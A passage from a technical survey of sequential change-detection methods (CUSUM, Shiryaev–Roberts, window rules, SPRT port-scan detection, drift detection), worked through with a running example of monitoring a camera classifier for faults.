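The word "vanishing" needs care at practical values of $\gamma$. With $m=4$ and a million inferences, the factor $e^{mI}$ is about 15,300 and the bound on an early alarm is about 6%. But this bound covers only stretches with no more than the average amount of evidence. Four flags in a row carry 16.7 nats, and under the corruption they appear immediately 20% of the time. Such luck becomes negligible relative to the total evidence over long stretches, but not over half a dozen inferences. The CUSUM in the table has a true mean time to a false alarm of 8.2 million inferences, for which $\ln\gamma/I$ is 6.6, but its worst-case delay is 6.4. So the formula gives the scale of the best possible delay, not a strict minimum at any particular $\gamma$.

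### False alarms within a fixed horizon

Lorden's parallel tests also give a bound on the horizon false-alarm probability. On a healthy system, each test without a lower boundary has a probability of at most $e^{-h}$ of ever reaching $h$. The CUSUM can raise an alarm within the first $N$ inferences only if at least one of the $N$ tests that start in that period does so. The probability of a union is at most the sum of the probabilities, hence

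$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(T \le N) \le N e^{-h}.$$

The bound needs no assumption about how the tests overlap, although successive tests share nearly all their data. To keep the probability of a false alarm within 10 million inferences, just under four days, to 1%, the operator sets

$$h = \ln\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{0.01} = 20.7.$$

The delays become roughly 9 and 89 inferences. Lorden's other bound guarantees that the same threshold gives a mean time to false alarm of at least a billion inferences, which is more than a year.

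In the running example, the true probability of a false alarm in those four days is about 0.2%. The mean time to false alarm gives nearly the same answer without the union bound, because false alarms from a CUSUM on independent flags come at nearly random times. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, report that for independent data and a long mean time, the time to false alarm is close to exponentially distributed for all the most popular procedures. The mean then determines the probability of a false alarm over any period. With the threshold of 13.8 and a true mean of 8.2 million inferences, the chance of a false alarm in one day is about 27%. Polunchenko and colleagues add that this need not hold for dependent data, for which they recommend directly controlling the probability of a false alarm within a window.

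If the operator doesn't know how long the monitor will run, the threshold can rise with time. *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proposed a CUSUM with a threshold that grows logarithmically. A simple choice of threshold at inference $n$ is $\ln\big(n(n+1)/\alpha\big)$. To raise an alarm, the test that starts at inference $j$ then has to reach at least $\ln\big(j(j+1)/\alpha\big)$, which it does on a healthy system with probability at most $\alpha/\big(j(j+1)\big)$. These probabilities sum to $\alpha$ over all $j$, because $\tfrac{1}{1\cdot 2}+\tfrac{1}{2\cdot 3}+\tfrac{1}{3\cdot 4}+\dots = 1$. The monitor's lifetime false-alarm probability is therefore at most $\alpha$, but its detection delay slowly lengthens as the threshold rises.

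| Requirement | Threshold | Delay, weight corruption | Delay, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to false alarm of at least 1 million | 13.8 | 6 | 59 |
| At most 1% within 10 million inferences | 20.7 | 9 | 89 |
| At most 1% over the whole lifetime (delay at the ten-millionth inference) | 36.8 | 15 | 158 |

All these delays are averages. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, replace the average with latency, the smallest delay that the rule exceeds with no more than a chosen probability. This suits an operator who must promise, for example, that the monitor will catch 99% of faults within a given time. They derive a lower bound on the latency of any rule, and detectors whose latency grows with the horizon at the same rate as that bound. Some of these detectors work even when the distributions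 before and after the change are unknown, as long as the two means differ and large deviations are rare enough.

### The criteria of Shiryaev, Lorden and Pollak

Which test counts as fastest depends on how one treats the unknown start of the fault. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, found that the existing criteria differ mainly in this treatment, and brought most of them into one framework by modelling the start as a random time.

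The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev took the Bayesian view in the early 1960s. In his model, a fault that has not yet begun has the same small probability $\rho$ of beginning at each inference. The operator limits the probability that the alarm comes before the fault and minimizes the average delay, with both averaged over this prior distribution. Shiryaev proved that the best rule raises the alarm when the updated probability of a fault reaches a threshold. If $O_n$ is the odds that a fault is present after inference $n$, the update is

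$$O_n = \frac{O_{n-1}+\rho}{1-\rho}\;e^{z_n}.$$

The term $\rho$ in the numerator allows for a fault that has only just begun, and it keeps the odds from falling toward zero during a long healthy period. Suppose $\rho$ is one in a million and flags begin after a long run of unflagged inferences. Two flags in a row raise the probability of the weight corruption to 0.6%, three to 29%, and four to 96%. If the prior is right, an operator who stops only when this probability is at least 99% has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm.

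This criterion is useful when there are records of how often components fail. *Change Detection Algorithms* suggests basing the prior on component lifetimes estimated in reliability studies, and illustrates how much the sum depends on the choice of $\rho$. For a new kind of fault, such as a type of input that nobody has thought of, there may be no defensible value of $\rho$.

Letting $\rho$ go to zero removes the prior. The odds also go to zero, but their ratio to $\rho$ has a limit, which obeys

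$$R_n = (1+R_{n-1})\,e^{z_n}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

The rule that raises an alarm when $R_n$ reaches a threshold $A$ is the *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure, named after Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts, who arrived at it independently in 1966. Multiplied out, $R_n$ is the sum of the likelihood ratios for all possible start times, whereas the CUSUM keeps only the largest. For the twelve inferences in the first table, $R_{12}$ is about 11.2 million. The start time with the largest ratio, inference 8, contributes 5.9 million, and most of the rest comes from start times just before it.

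The false-alarm guarantee for this rule has a short proof. On a healthy system, the expected value of $e^{z_n}$ is 1, so the expected value of $R_n$ grows by 1 with every inference. Therefore $R_n - n$ has expected value zero, and this remains true at the moment of the alarm. The expected number of inferences before a false alarm thus equals the expected value of $R$ at the alarm, which is at least $A$. Since a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, a Shiryaev–Roberts rule with $A = e^h$ never raises its alarm later than a CUSUM with threshold $h$. The CUSUM's mean time to false alarm is therefore also at least $e^h$, which proves Lorden's guarantee a second time without Page's formula.

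Polunchenko and colleagues describe a setting where the Shiryaev–Roberts rule is exactly optimal. The operator accepts repeated false alarms and restarts the monitor after each one, and the fault occurs long after start-up. The rule then has the shortest average delay among all rules with the same mean time between false alarms. Moshe Pollak and Alexander Tartakovsky proved this in 2009 with computer network surveillance in mind, where a missed attack is much worse than a needless check.

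Lorden's criterion requires no prior and makes no assumption about what determines when the fault starts. The start may depend on the flags so far, as it would if an intruder watched the monitor and waited for the least favourable state. Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, used a milder criterion. It still takes the worst case over the start of the fault but averages over the preceding flags, given that the rule has not yet raised an alarm. This fits faults whose timing does not depend on the monitor's state, such as a bit flipped by radiation.

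| Criterion | Limit on false alarms | Delay to minimize | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiryaev | Probability of an alarm before the fault | Average over the prior | Threshold on the probability of a fault |
| Lorden | Mean time to false alarm | Worst case over the start and the preceding flags | CUSUM |
| Pollak | Mean time to false alarm | Worst case over the start, average over the preceding flags | No general exact solution as of 2013 |
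| Late fault after many restarts | Mean time between false alarms | Average once the process has settled | Shiryaev–Roberts |

Polunchenko and colleagues prefer Pollak's criterion for practical work and call Lorden's overly pessimistic, since it takes the worst case twice. Wang and Xie's analysis shows that the two criteria give the same value for a CUSUM. A fault present from the first inference starts with the sum at zero, which is the worst state that any history of flags can produce. In the running example, a healthy system's sum is zero about 96% of the time, so an operator should normally expect the worst case.

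The two criteria disagree about which rule is best. Pollak modified the Shiryaev–Roberts rule to start from a random value instead of zero, so that the average delay is the same whenever the fault begins. He proved that the difference between its worst conditional delay and the smallest possible one shrinks to zero as the mean time to false alarm grows. This result is stronger than Lorden's, which concerned the ratio of the delays and would allow a difference of several inferences to persist.

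### Moustakides's theorem

Lorden had left open whether some rule could slightly outperform the CUSUM at an ordinary false-alarm rate. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that the CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, meaning that no rule with at least as long a mean time to false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay. For the weight corruption, no rule with a mean time to false alarm of at least 8.2 million inferences can have a worst-case delay below the CUSUM's 6.4 inferences, however much memory or computing power it uses.

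An exact result is possible because the CUSUM's expected delay is longest when it is at zero, a state it returns to repeatedly. For any rule, the worst-case delay is at least as large as a weighted average of its expected delays over different fault start times and histories of flags. If the weights are positive only when the CUSUM is at zero, the CUSUM's weighted average equals its worst case, so it is enough to show that no other rule with the same mean time to false alarm has a smaller average. With suitable weights, this becomes a problem of when to stop a single process on a healthy system, and the solution is to stop when the CUSUM reaches a threshold. Ya'acov Ritov gave another proof in 1990, based on decision theory.

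The theorem assumes that the observations are independent, with one known distribution before the change and another after it. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* extends the result to a class of continuous-time processes with independent increments, by approximating them with observations at equal intervals. Neither result covers flags that depend on one another.

The CUSUM is also optimal only for the fault flag rate that the operator used to compute the evidence. Suppose the operator set up the CUSUM for the weight corruption, with a threshold of 13.8, but the fault is unfamiliar images. The sum drifts downwards by 0.37 nats per inference, as it did in Wald's test, but the test restarts each time the sum returns to zero, and eventually a cluster of flags raises the sum to the threshold. This takes about 200 inferences on average, or 7 seconds, compared with about 59 inferences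 for a CUSUM with the same threshold that uses the correct rate of 13.6%.

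## 1956 to 2012: counting rules and exact calculations for yes/no data

The prototype monitor in the running example uses its two-of-three rule instead of a CUSUM. Such rules come from factory control charts.

### Window rules

On a control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, an inspector plots successive measurements against time and investigates any point more than three standard deviations from the mean. This rule is slow to detect small shifts. In 1956 a handbook from Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system, added rules for clusters of less extreme points. One called for action when two of three successive points lay more than two standard deviations from the mean on the same side, and another when four of five lay more than one standard deviation away. Lloyd Nelson included both in a list of eight rules published in 1984.

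These are *window rules*, which raise an alarm when at least $k$ of the last $n$ observations meet some condition. Each extra rule catches patterns that the others miss but also adds false alarms. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about one in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, and the two-of-three rule on that side gives a false alarm about every 1,020 points. That is six weeks on a chart with one point an hour, but 34 seconds for the camera in the running example.

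### The two-of-three rule as a three-state chain

The figure of 1,020 comes from a small calculation that works for any flag rate $p$. Whether the next inference can trigger the two-of-three alarm depends only on the previous two, so a monitor that has not yet raised an alarm is in one of three states. Let $M_0$ be the expected number of further inferences until the alarm when neither of the last two carried a flag, $M_1$ when the latest one did, and $M_2$ when only the one before it did. From the first state, a flag leads to the second state and anything else changes nothing. From the other two states, a flag triggers the alarm. Hence

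$$M_0 = 1 + pM_1 + (1-p)M_0, \qquad M_1 = 1 + (1-p)M_2, \qquad M_2 = 1 + (1-p)M_0,$$

and solving for $M_0$ gives

$$M_0 = \frac{1/p + 2 - p}{p(2-p)}.$$

At the healthy flag rate of 1.03%, the monitor raises a false alarm about every 4,834 inferences, or 161 seconds, even though the false-alarm probability per window is only 0.00032.

The same formula, with the fault flag rate in place of the healthy one, gives a mean detection delay of 3.2 inferences for the weight corruption and 36 for unfamiliar images.

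Sateesan and Dushku also work out a more conservative rule, an alarm at four flags in six inferences. They give its mean time to false alarm as 9.2 million inferences, if flags are independent. The alarm comes on a flagged inference when exactly three of the five before it also carried flags. Those three can be arranged in 10 ways, and each arrangement, together with the final flag, has a probability of about $p^4$, so the mean time is roughly $1/(10p^4)$, or 8.9 million inferences. Allowing for the unflagged inferences in each pattern, and for cases where the alarm has already sounded, raises this to 9.2 million, which matches the published figure and amounts to three and a half days of video. However, the chance of catching the weight corruption within twelve inferences falls from at least 99% under the two-of-three rule to 93.6%.

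### Brook and Evans's method

The three equations above are an instance of a general method that D. Brook and D. A. Evans published for the CUSUM in 1972. They treated the monitor as a *Markov chain*, a system whose next state depends only on its present state and on chance. List every state in which the alarm has not sounded, and let $R$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each of these states to each other one. For the two-of-three rule,

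$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1-p & p & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1-p \\ 1-p & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second and third rows add up to less than 1, and the missing probability $p$ is the chance of an alarm. If $M$ is the column of expected times to the alarm from each state, then $M = \mathbf{1} + RM$, so

$$M = (I-R)^{-1}\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For the four-of-six rule, the states are the 26 patterns of five inferences with at most three flags.

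The matrix also gives the whole distribution of the time to an alarm. The probability that a monitor has not raised an alarm after $n$ inferences is the sum of the entries in the starting state's row of $R^n$. Under the four-of-six rule, the probability of a false alarm on a healthy system is about 1.2% within an hour and 25% within a day. Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023), in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*, describe limits on this probability and on the mean time to a false alarm as the two most common ways to set a CUSUM's threshold.

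The state of a CUSUM is the current value of the sum. If the observations are continuous measurements, the sum can take any value between zero and the threshold, and the equations for the mean become integral equations. Polunchenko (2016), in *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart*, notes that these seldom have a closed-form solution, so the usual approach is to replace the interval with a grid of points and solve a system of linear equations. This gives an approximation that improves as the grid gets finer. For flags, a suitable choice of scores makes the answer exact.

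### The Bernoulli CUSUM

Classifying an item as good or defective gives a Bernoulli variable, which takes only the values 0 and 1. Factories used to group inspected items, for example into blocks of 100, and chart the number of defective items in each block. Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999), in *A CUSUM chart for monitoring a proportion when inspecting continuously*, studied a CUSUM for the case where every item is inspected. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, explain that this CUSUM treats each item as a sample of one, so it does not have to wait for a block to fill.

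The scores are the familiar log-likelihood ratios, 4.168 and −1.083 nats for the weight corruption, rescaled. Dividing both by the distance between them, 5.251, changes nothing of substance if the threshold is divided by the same number, and the recursion becomes

$$B_n = \max(0,\; B_{n-1} + X_n - r), \qquad r = \frac{1.083}{5.251} = 0.206,$$

where $X_n$ is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. The constant $r$ is the *reference rate*. The sum rises on average when the flag rate is above $r$ and falls when it is below. For any pair of rates,

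$$r = \frac{\ln\dfrac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}}{\ln\dfrac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)}},$$

which always lies between $p_0$ and $p_1$.

Reynolds and Stoumbos found that, provided $p_0$ is not large, a very slight change to $p_1$ is enough to make $r$ equal to $1/m$ for some whole number $m$. Here, lowering the assumed fault rate $p_1$ from 66.5% to 64.9% makes the reference rate $r$ exactly one fifth. Multiplying the scores by five gives +4 for a flag and −1 for an unflagged inference. The sum is then a whole number, so a CUSUM with a threshold of 14 has only the states 0 to 13, and Brook and Evans's method gives its exact run lengths. Mousavi and Reynolds see no harm in the adjustment, because they regard $p_1$ as a setting that makes the chart more sensitive to small or to large increases and don't consider its precise value critical.

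The same sum can be computed from the gaps between flags. Each flag changes the sum by 4 minus the number of unflagged inferences since the last flag, and the sum cannot fall below zero. Quality engineers had already charted such gaps, and Reynolds and Stoumbos showed that a CUSUM of gaps is equivalent to a CUSUM of flags with a head start.

With whole-number scores, an operator also cannot set the mean time to false alarm exactly. In the running example, a threshold of 12 gives 730,000 inferences, 13 gives 4.3 million, 14 gives 8.2 million and 15 gives 18 million, so no threshold gives one million. Three flags in a row are enough to reach 12, but reaching 13 takes at least four, and each additional flag required makes a false alarm far less likely. Fractional scores help little, because a short run of flags can still produce only a few different sums. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in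 *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, had this problem when using the CUSUM as a benchmark. They aimed for a mean time to false alarm of 500 observations and usually got between 500 and 600, but for a change from 10% to 90% they could not find a threshold that gave a mean between 400 and 800.

Setting the threshold by exact calculation can also shorten the delay considerably, compared with relying on the general guarantee that the mean time to false alarm is at least $e^h$. For a CUSUM set up for unfamiliar images, with $p_1 = 0.136$, the reference rate is almost exactly one twentieth, so a flagged inference scores +19 and an unflagged one scores −1, in units of 0.136 nats. To guarantee a mean of a million inferences, the operator would set the threshold at 13.8 nats, or 102 units. The true mean at that threshold is 22 million. A threshold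 of 80 units gives a mean of 1.1 million and cuts the delay from about 59 inferences to about 47.

### Window rules and the CUSUM compared

With a score of +4 for each flagged inference, −1 for each unflagged one, and a threshold of 7, the CUSUM never raises its alarm later than the two-of-three rule does. Two flags in a row bring the sum to 8, and two flags separated by one unflagged inference bring it to 7. These are the patterns that trigger the two-of-three rule. The CUSUM also alarms on some longer patterns. For example, flags at inferences 1, 4 and 8 take the sum through 4, 3, 2, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 7, although no three successive inferences contain two flags.

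A threshold of 14 corresponds in the same way to the four-of-six rule. Four flags add 16 to the sum, so it still reaches 14 with two unflagged inferences among them. Five flags add 20, so they can be spread over as many as eleven inferences, and six flags over sixteen, as long as the sum does not return to zero on the way.

The table gives exact values for independent flags. The last row is a CUSUM designed for unfamiliar images, with its threshold chosen to give a mean time to false alarm similar to that of the two rules above it.

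| Rule | Mean time to false alarm (inferences) | At 30 a second | Delay, weight corruption (66.5%) | Delay, unfamiliar images (13.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 4,834 | 2.7 minutes | 3.2 | 36 |
| CUSUM +4/−1, threshold 7 | 4,765 | 2.6 minutes | 3.2 | 34 |
| Four of six | 9.2 million | 3.6 days | 6.7 | 488 |
| CUSUM +4/−1, threshold 14 | 8.2 million | 3.2 days | 6.4 | 208 |
| CUSUM +19/−1, threshold 95 | 8.6 million | 3.3 days | 8.7 | 55 |

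The delays assume that the fault is present from the first inference. Mousavi and Reynolds prefer to assume that it begins after the monitor has run for a while, and to average over the states the monitor is likely to be in at that point. Its window or sum occasionally already includes a recent flag, so the alarm can come slightly sooner. For the rules in the table, this shortens the mean delay by less than one inference.

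For the weight corruption, the choice between a window rule and the matching CUSUM hardly matters, because the corruption produces so many flags that four almost always arrive close together. For unfamiliar images, flags come about seven inferences apart on average, and the four-of-six rule raises an alarm only when four happen to fall within six inferences. The CUSUM with scores of +4 and −1 can also raise an alarm on looser clusters, which more than halves the delay. It needs no more hardware, since its sum fits in a four-bit counter and the four-of-six rule requires storing whether each of the previous five inferences was flagged.

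### The cost of assuming the wrong fault

That CUSUM is still badly suited to unfamiliar images because their flag rate of 13.6% is below its reference rate of 20%, which causes the downward drift described earlier.

The effect of raising the threshold also depends on whether a fault lies above or below the reference rate. When the fault is above it, the sum climbs steadily, so each increase in the threshold adds a roughly fixed delay. For the weight corruption, this is about 3 inferences for every additional 7 units. For a fault below the reference rate, each increase multiplies the delay. With unfamiliar images, thresholds of 7, 14 and 21 give mean delays of 34, 208 and about 860 inferences. An operator who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore lose most of the monitor's sensitivity to weak faults without noticing any change in how it handles strong ones.

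The mistake costs much less in the other direction. The CUSUM designed for unfamiliar images takes 8.7 inferences to detect the weight corruption instead of 6.4, a difference of less than a tenth of a second, and it detects unfamiliar images about 150 inferences sooner. If both faults are possible and the operator can run only one CUSUM, these figures favour the one with the lower reference rate. (Later methods avoid the choice by averaging the evidence over many possible fault rates.)

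However, a low reference rate makes the mean time to false alarm more sensitive to errors in the healthy rate. If the healthy flag rate in service is 2% instead of 1.03%, that time falls from 9.2 million inferences to about 670,000 (six hours) for the four-of-six rule, and from 8.2 million to about 540,000 for the CUSUM with scores of +4 and −1. For the CUSUM designed for unfamiliar images, it falls from 8.6 million to about 100,000 (less than an hour).

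Sateesan and Dushku's 1.03% comes from 8,000 images, so its standard error is about 0.11 percentage points. If the true rate is two standard errors higher, the four-of-six rule's mean time to false alarm is about 4.2 million inferences, less than half the published figure.

### Adjusting for each case

The healthy rate may also differ from one observation to the next for known reasons. In surgery, for example, some patients are much more likely to die than others, however well the operation goes. A plain CUSUM of deaths could raise an alarm simply because a hospital had begun to accept sicker patients.

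Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved this by giving each patient a separate pair of scores. They had records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998, with 461 deaths within 30 days. From the first two years they fitted a model that predicts each patient's risk of death, $p_t$, from the Parsonnet score, a standard measure based on age, diabetes, kidney function and similar factors. The predicted risk ranged from 2.5% to 86%. The fault they wanted to detect was a rise in the odds of death by a factor $R$, the same for every patient. The log-likelihood ratios are then

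$$\ln\frac{R}{1-p_t+Rp_t} \;\text{ for a death}, \qquad \ln\frac{1}{1-p_t+Rp_t} \;\text{ for a survival}.$$

With $R=2$, the death of a patient in the lowest risk group adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient with a Parsonnet score of 50, whose risk is about 54%, a death adds 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43. Page's recursion is otherwise unchanged. A threshold of 4.5 gave about 9,600 patients between false alarms, or roughly nine years at that centre.

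Without the adjustment, the CUSUM made the trainee surgeons look much better than their colleagues. Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients died, but the trainees operated on straightforward cases, and if an operation ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record. Steiner and colleagues also warn that the risk model may omit a relevant factor, so an independent assessor should examine the deaths behind any alarm before anyone blames the surgeon.

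Hospitals commonly use an alternative, a running total of expected minus observed deaths. This total has no floor at zero, so it shares a weakness with Wald's unrestarted sum that Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, call "building up credit". In one of their simulations, expected mortality was 10% and six patients in a row died shortly before the hundredth operation. At the hundredth patient, the CUSUM was above its threshold in every run, but the running total was beyond its limit in only 32%. The running total did better than the CUSUM over the first 50 patients when mortality had doubled from 1% to 2% at the start, before any credit could build up.

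The method carries over to flags if the operator knows what makes healthy inferences more likely to trigger them. Suppose the camera's healthy flag rate is 1.03% by day and 5% at night. The night rate is exactly the reference rate of the CUSUM designed for unfamiliar images, so at night its sum no longer falls on average and it raises a false alarm about every 540 inferences, or 18 seconds. A rise from 1.03% to 13.6% multiplies the odds of a flag by about 15. With $R=15$ and $p_t = 5\%$, a flag at night adds 2.2 nats instead of 2.6 and an unflagged inference subtracts 0.53 instead of 0.14, so the sum again falls on average when the system is healthy.

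Even with adjusted scores, the threshold needed for a given false-alarm rate depends on the mix of cases. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, calculated false-alarm rates for more than 100,000 combinations of patient mix and chart design. He multiplied the scores by a large number, rounded them to whole numbers, and then applied Brook and Evans's method. In some cases a change in the mix almost doubled the expected number of false alarms, and mixes with lower average risk produced more false alarms. An operator who sets the threshold on a difficult mix of scenes should therefore recalculate it if the mix becomes easier.

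### An unknown healthy rate

Sometimes there is no reliable estimate of the healthy rate. For this case, Ross and colleagues compared earlier and later parts of the same stream. After each observation, their method considers every point at which the stream could be split in two. For each split, it uses Fisher's exact test to calculate the probability that so few of the flags would fall in the earlier part if the rate had never changed. This probability does not depend on the underlying rate, because the test takes the total number of flags as given. The method raises an alarm if the strongest result over all the splits exceeds a threshold.

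The thresholds come from a million simulated streams with a flag rate of 50%, which Ross and colleagues treat as the least favourable case. At other rates, the method gives false alarms less often than intended. With a target mean of 500 observations between false alarms, the actual mean was close to 500 for flag rates of 20% or more but about 1,000 at 1%, which is in the range that matters for the running example. To save memory, the method can store only the most recent observations and a count of the earlier flags.

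The method works better the more healthy data it has. When the rate rose from 10% to 30% after 300 observations, the method took about 21 observations to raise the alarm, compared with 19.5 for a CUSUM given both rates. When the rise came after only 50 observations, the method took about 42 and the CUSUM 19.4. At a healthy rate of 1%, 50 inferences contain on average half a flag, so estimating that rate takes much longer. If a system is already faulty at start-up, the method has no healthy data for comparison.

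Ross and colleagues also tested a CUSUM whose assumed rates were both ten percentage points too high. Its delay was 70.5 for the same rise from 10% to 30% after 50 observations, and 497 instead of 44 for a rise from 10% to 20%. They conclude that their own method is the better choice when the rates are uncertain. The delay of 497 was just the CUSUM's mean time to false alarm, because the CUSUM assumed a healthy rate of 20%, the same as the faulty stream's actual rate. This CUSUM would also have raised very few false alarms at the true healthy rate of 10%, so the two methods were no longer being compared at equal false-alarm rates. The added delay depends on this particular error, and an assumed healthy rate that is too low would cause extra false alarms instead.

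### When there are only a few observations

All these methods need enough observations, which a camera supplies within seconds but other sources may not. In *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, Butt (2026) studied Bitcoin-OTC, a network in which traders rate one another and the median trader has received only two ratings. Butt reduced each rating to positive or not, added simulated dishonest traders to the real network, and ran a CUSUM for every trader, assuming that 10% of an honest trader's ratings and 30% of a dishonest trader's ratings are negative.

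At those rates, 49% of dishonest traders and 81% of honest traders with two ratings have no negative ones. No method that looks only at a trader's own ratings can tell these two groups apart. Butt puts the best achievable F1 score for this type of attack at 0.451 out of a maximum of 1. The F1 score combines the share of culprits a method finds with the share of its accusations that are correct. The derivation uses the classifier that always picks the more probable verdict. This classifier makes the fewest mistakes but does not always have the highest F1 score, so 0.451 is better treated as a rough guide than as a strict limit.

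Each negative rating adds $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, to the CUSUM, and the threshold is 3.0, so an alarm takes at least three negative ratings. A trader with only two ratings can never trigger it, and that trader's trust score depends only on a weighted average of the ratings.

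## 2004 to 2024: network intrusions and classifiers that go out of date

Network defenders also have to work with few observations, because by the time an intruder has left many, they have usually learned a good deal about the network. Four or five observations were enough to detect one common kind of intrusion. Software produced these flags, whereas factories and hospitals had relied on people to record each defect or death.

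### Port scans as runs of failed connections

Before breaking into a network, attackers often run a port scan, trying to connect to many addresses to find a machine with a vulnerable service. Scan detectors of the early 2000s mostly counted connections. By default, the intrusion detection program Snort raised an alarm for any outside computer that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. An attacker could evade this rule by scanning more slowly, and a search engine's crawler could trigger it through ordinary visits.

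Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used failed connections instead. A scanner doesn't know which addresses are in use, so most of its attempts fail, while ordinary visitors nearly always contact machines that exist. Their detector runs a separate SPRT for each outside computer. It counts only the computer's first attempt to connect to each local address, and flags the attempt if it fails. They assumed that a benign computer fails on 20% of its attempts and a scanner on 80%, and aimed for a false-alarm probability of 1% and a detection probability of 99%.

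With these rates, a failure adds $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats and a success subtracts the same amount. The boundaries are at $\pm\ln 99 = \pm 4.60$, so the test classifies a computer as a scanner once its failures outnumber its successes by four, and as benign once its successes lead by four. The speed of the scan makes no difference, because the total changes only when a connection succeeds or fails.

Wald's formula gives an average of 5.4 connections to catch a scanner. The exact average, which is easy to find because all the steps are of equal size, is 6.6, with an error probability of 1/257, or 0.4%, in each direction. In recorded traffic from two research laboratories, the detector needed only 4.0 to 4.3 connections for known scanners. Real scanners seem to have been easier to catch than assumed, since an average of 4.1, when the minimum is 4, implies that about 99% of their connections failed.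 Jung and colleagues instead took the result as a sign that the assumed rates closely matched real behaviour.

The table compares three detectors on one day of traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, excluding worms. Bro, which both laboratories already used, raised an alarm after attempts to reach 20 different addresses. For common services, it counted only failed attempts.

| Detector | Scanners found | Alarms that were correct | Average addresses contacted before the alarm |
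|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT | 96.0% | 96.3% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 15.0% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 12.6% | 61.5% | 14.1 |

The first column is biased in favor of the SPRT. Nobody knew which outside computers were scanning, so Jung and colleagues counted a computer as a suspected scanner if at least 80% of the local addresses it tried had failed to answer. The SPRT detects nearly the same property, and they call their argument "nearly circular". A fairer comparison uses only the 121 scanners that Bro had identified. The SPRT found all of them, after an average of 4.0 addresses compared with 21.4 for Bro, and Snort found 63.

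The test raises more false alarms when the assumed rates are wrong for some computers. Among the 2,811 benign computers at Berkeley that contacted at least four addresses, 33 (1.2%) triggered a false alarm. At the other laboratory, none of 96 did. The Berkeley rate is close to the 1% target but three times the exact figure of 0.4%, even though most benign computers never had a first contact fail. Of the 33, 29 were web crawlers and proxies, which follow dead links or pass on other people's traffic. The guarantee covers only computers that fail on 20% or less of their first contacts, and a crawler that fails on 40% has about a 16% chance of being flagged as a scanner.

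The fault flag rate also depends on how densely the network fills its address space, because a random probe of a crowded network often finds a machine. If scanners failed on only 60% of their attempts, a test designed for that rate would need an average of 11.8 connections by Wald's formula. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) returned to the method for networks where machines and services come and go.

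Jung and colleagues also assumed that the outcomes of different attempts are independent, but an attacker can easily break this assumption. Someone who knows a few working servers at the site can contact one of them after every blind probe. Failures and successes then alternate, so the sum keeps moving one step up and one step down. An attacker can also forge the sender's address to get an innocent computer blocked.

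Better detection also created a practical problem, because the Berkeley laboratory's blocking mechanism couldn't handle thousands of new blocks a day. In one day there, the SPRT raised alarms for nearly 14,000 computers, most of them presumably infected with worms, while Bro raised alarms for 122.

Wald's test suits this task better than it suits continuous monitoring, because an outside computer that scans has usually done so since its first contact. But the detector stops examining a computer after reaching a verdict, so it would miss one that is judged benign and later infected by a worm. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, combined a modified sequential test with a limit on the rate of new connections to address infected machines. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*,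 applied sequential testing to the rate at which a machine contacts new destinations.

### Wrong predictions as flags

A classifier can go out of date without any fault in its software. Fraudsters change their methods, for example, and a model trained on last year's fraud starts to miss this year's. Machine-learning researchers call such a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers *concept drift*. If the correct answer arrives soon after each prediction, every wrong prediction can serve as a flag, and the healthy flag rate is the classifier's normal error rate.

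The Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed, keeps a running error rate $p_i$ over all $i$ predictions so far, with its standard deviation

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

It also stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i+s_i$ was lowest. The method issues a warning when

$$p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$$

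and declares drift when the left side reaches $p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$. It then trains a new model on the examples that have arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls again before reaching the drift level, the method treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

Gama and colleagues describe the two levels as 95% and 99% confidence. Those percentages apply to a single comparison at a moment chosen in advance, but the method makes a comparison after every prediction, always against the classifier's best performance so far. The rule therefore guarantees no mean time to false alarm and no bound on the probability of a false alarm within any horizon. The paper's only direct evidence on false alarms is one run on census data from a single point in time, in which the method never declared drift.

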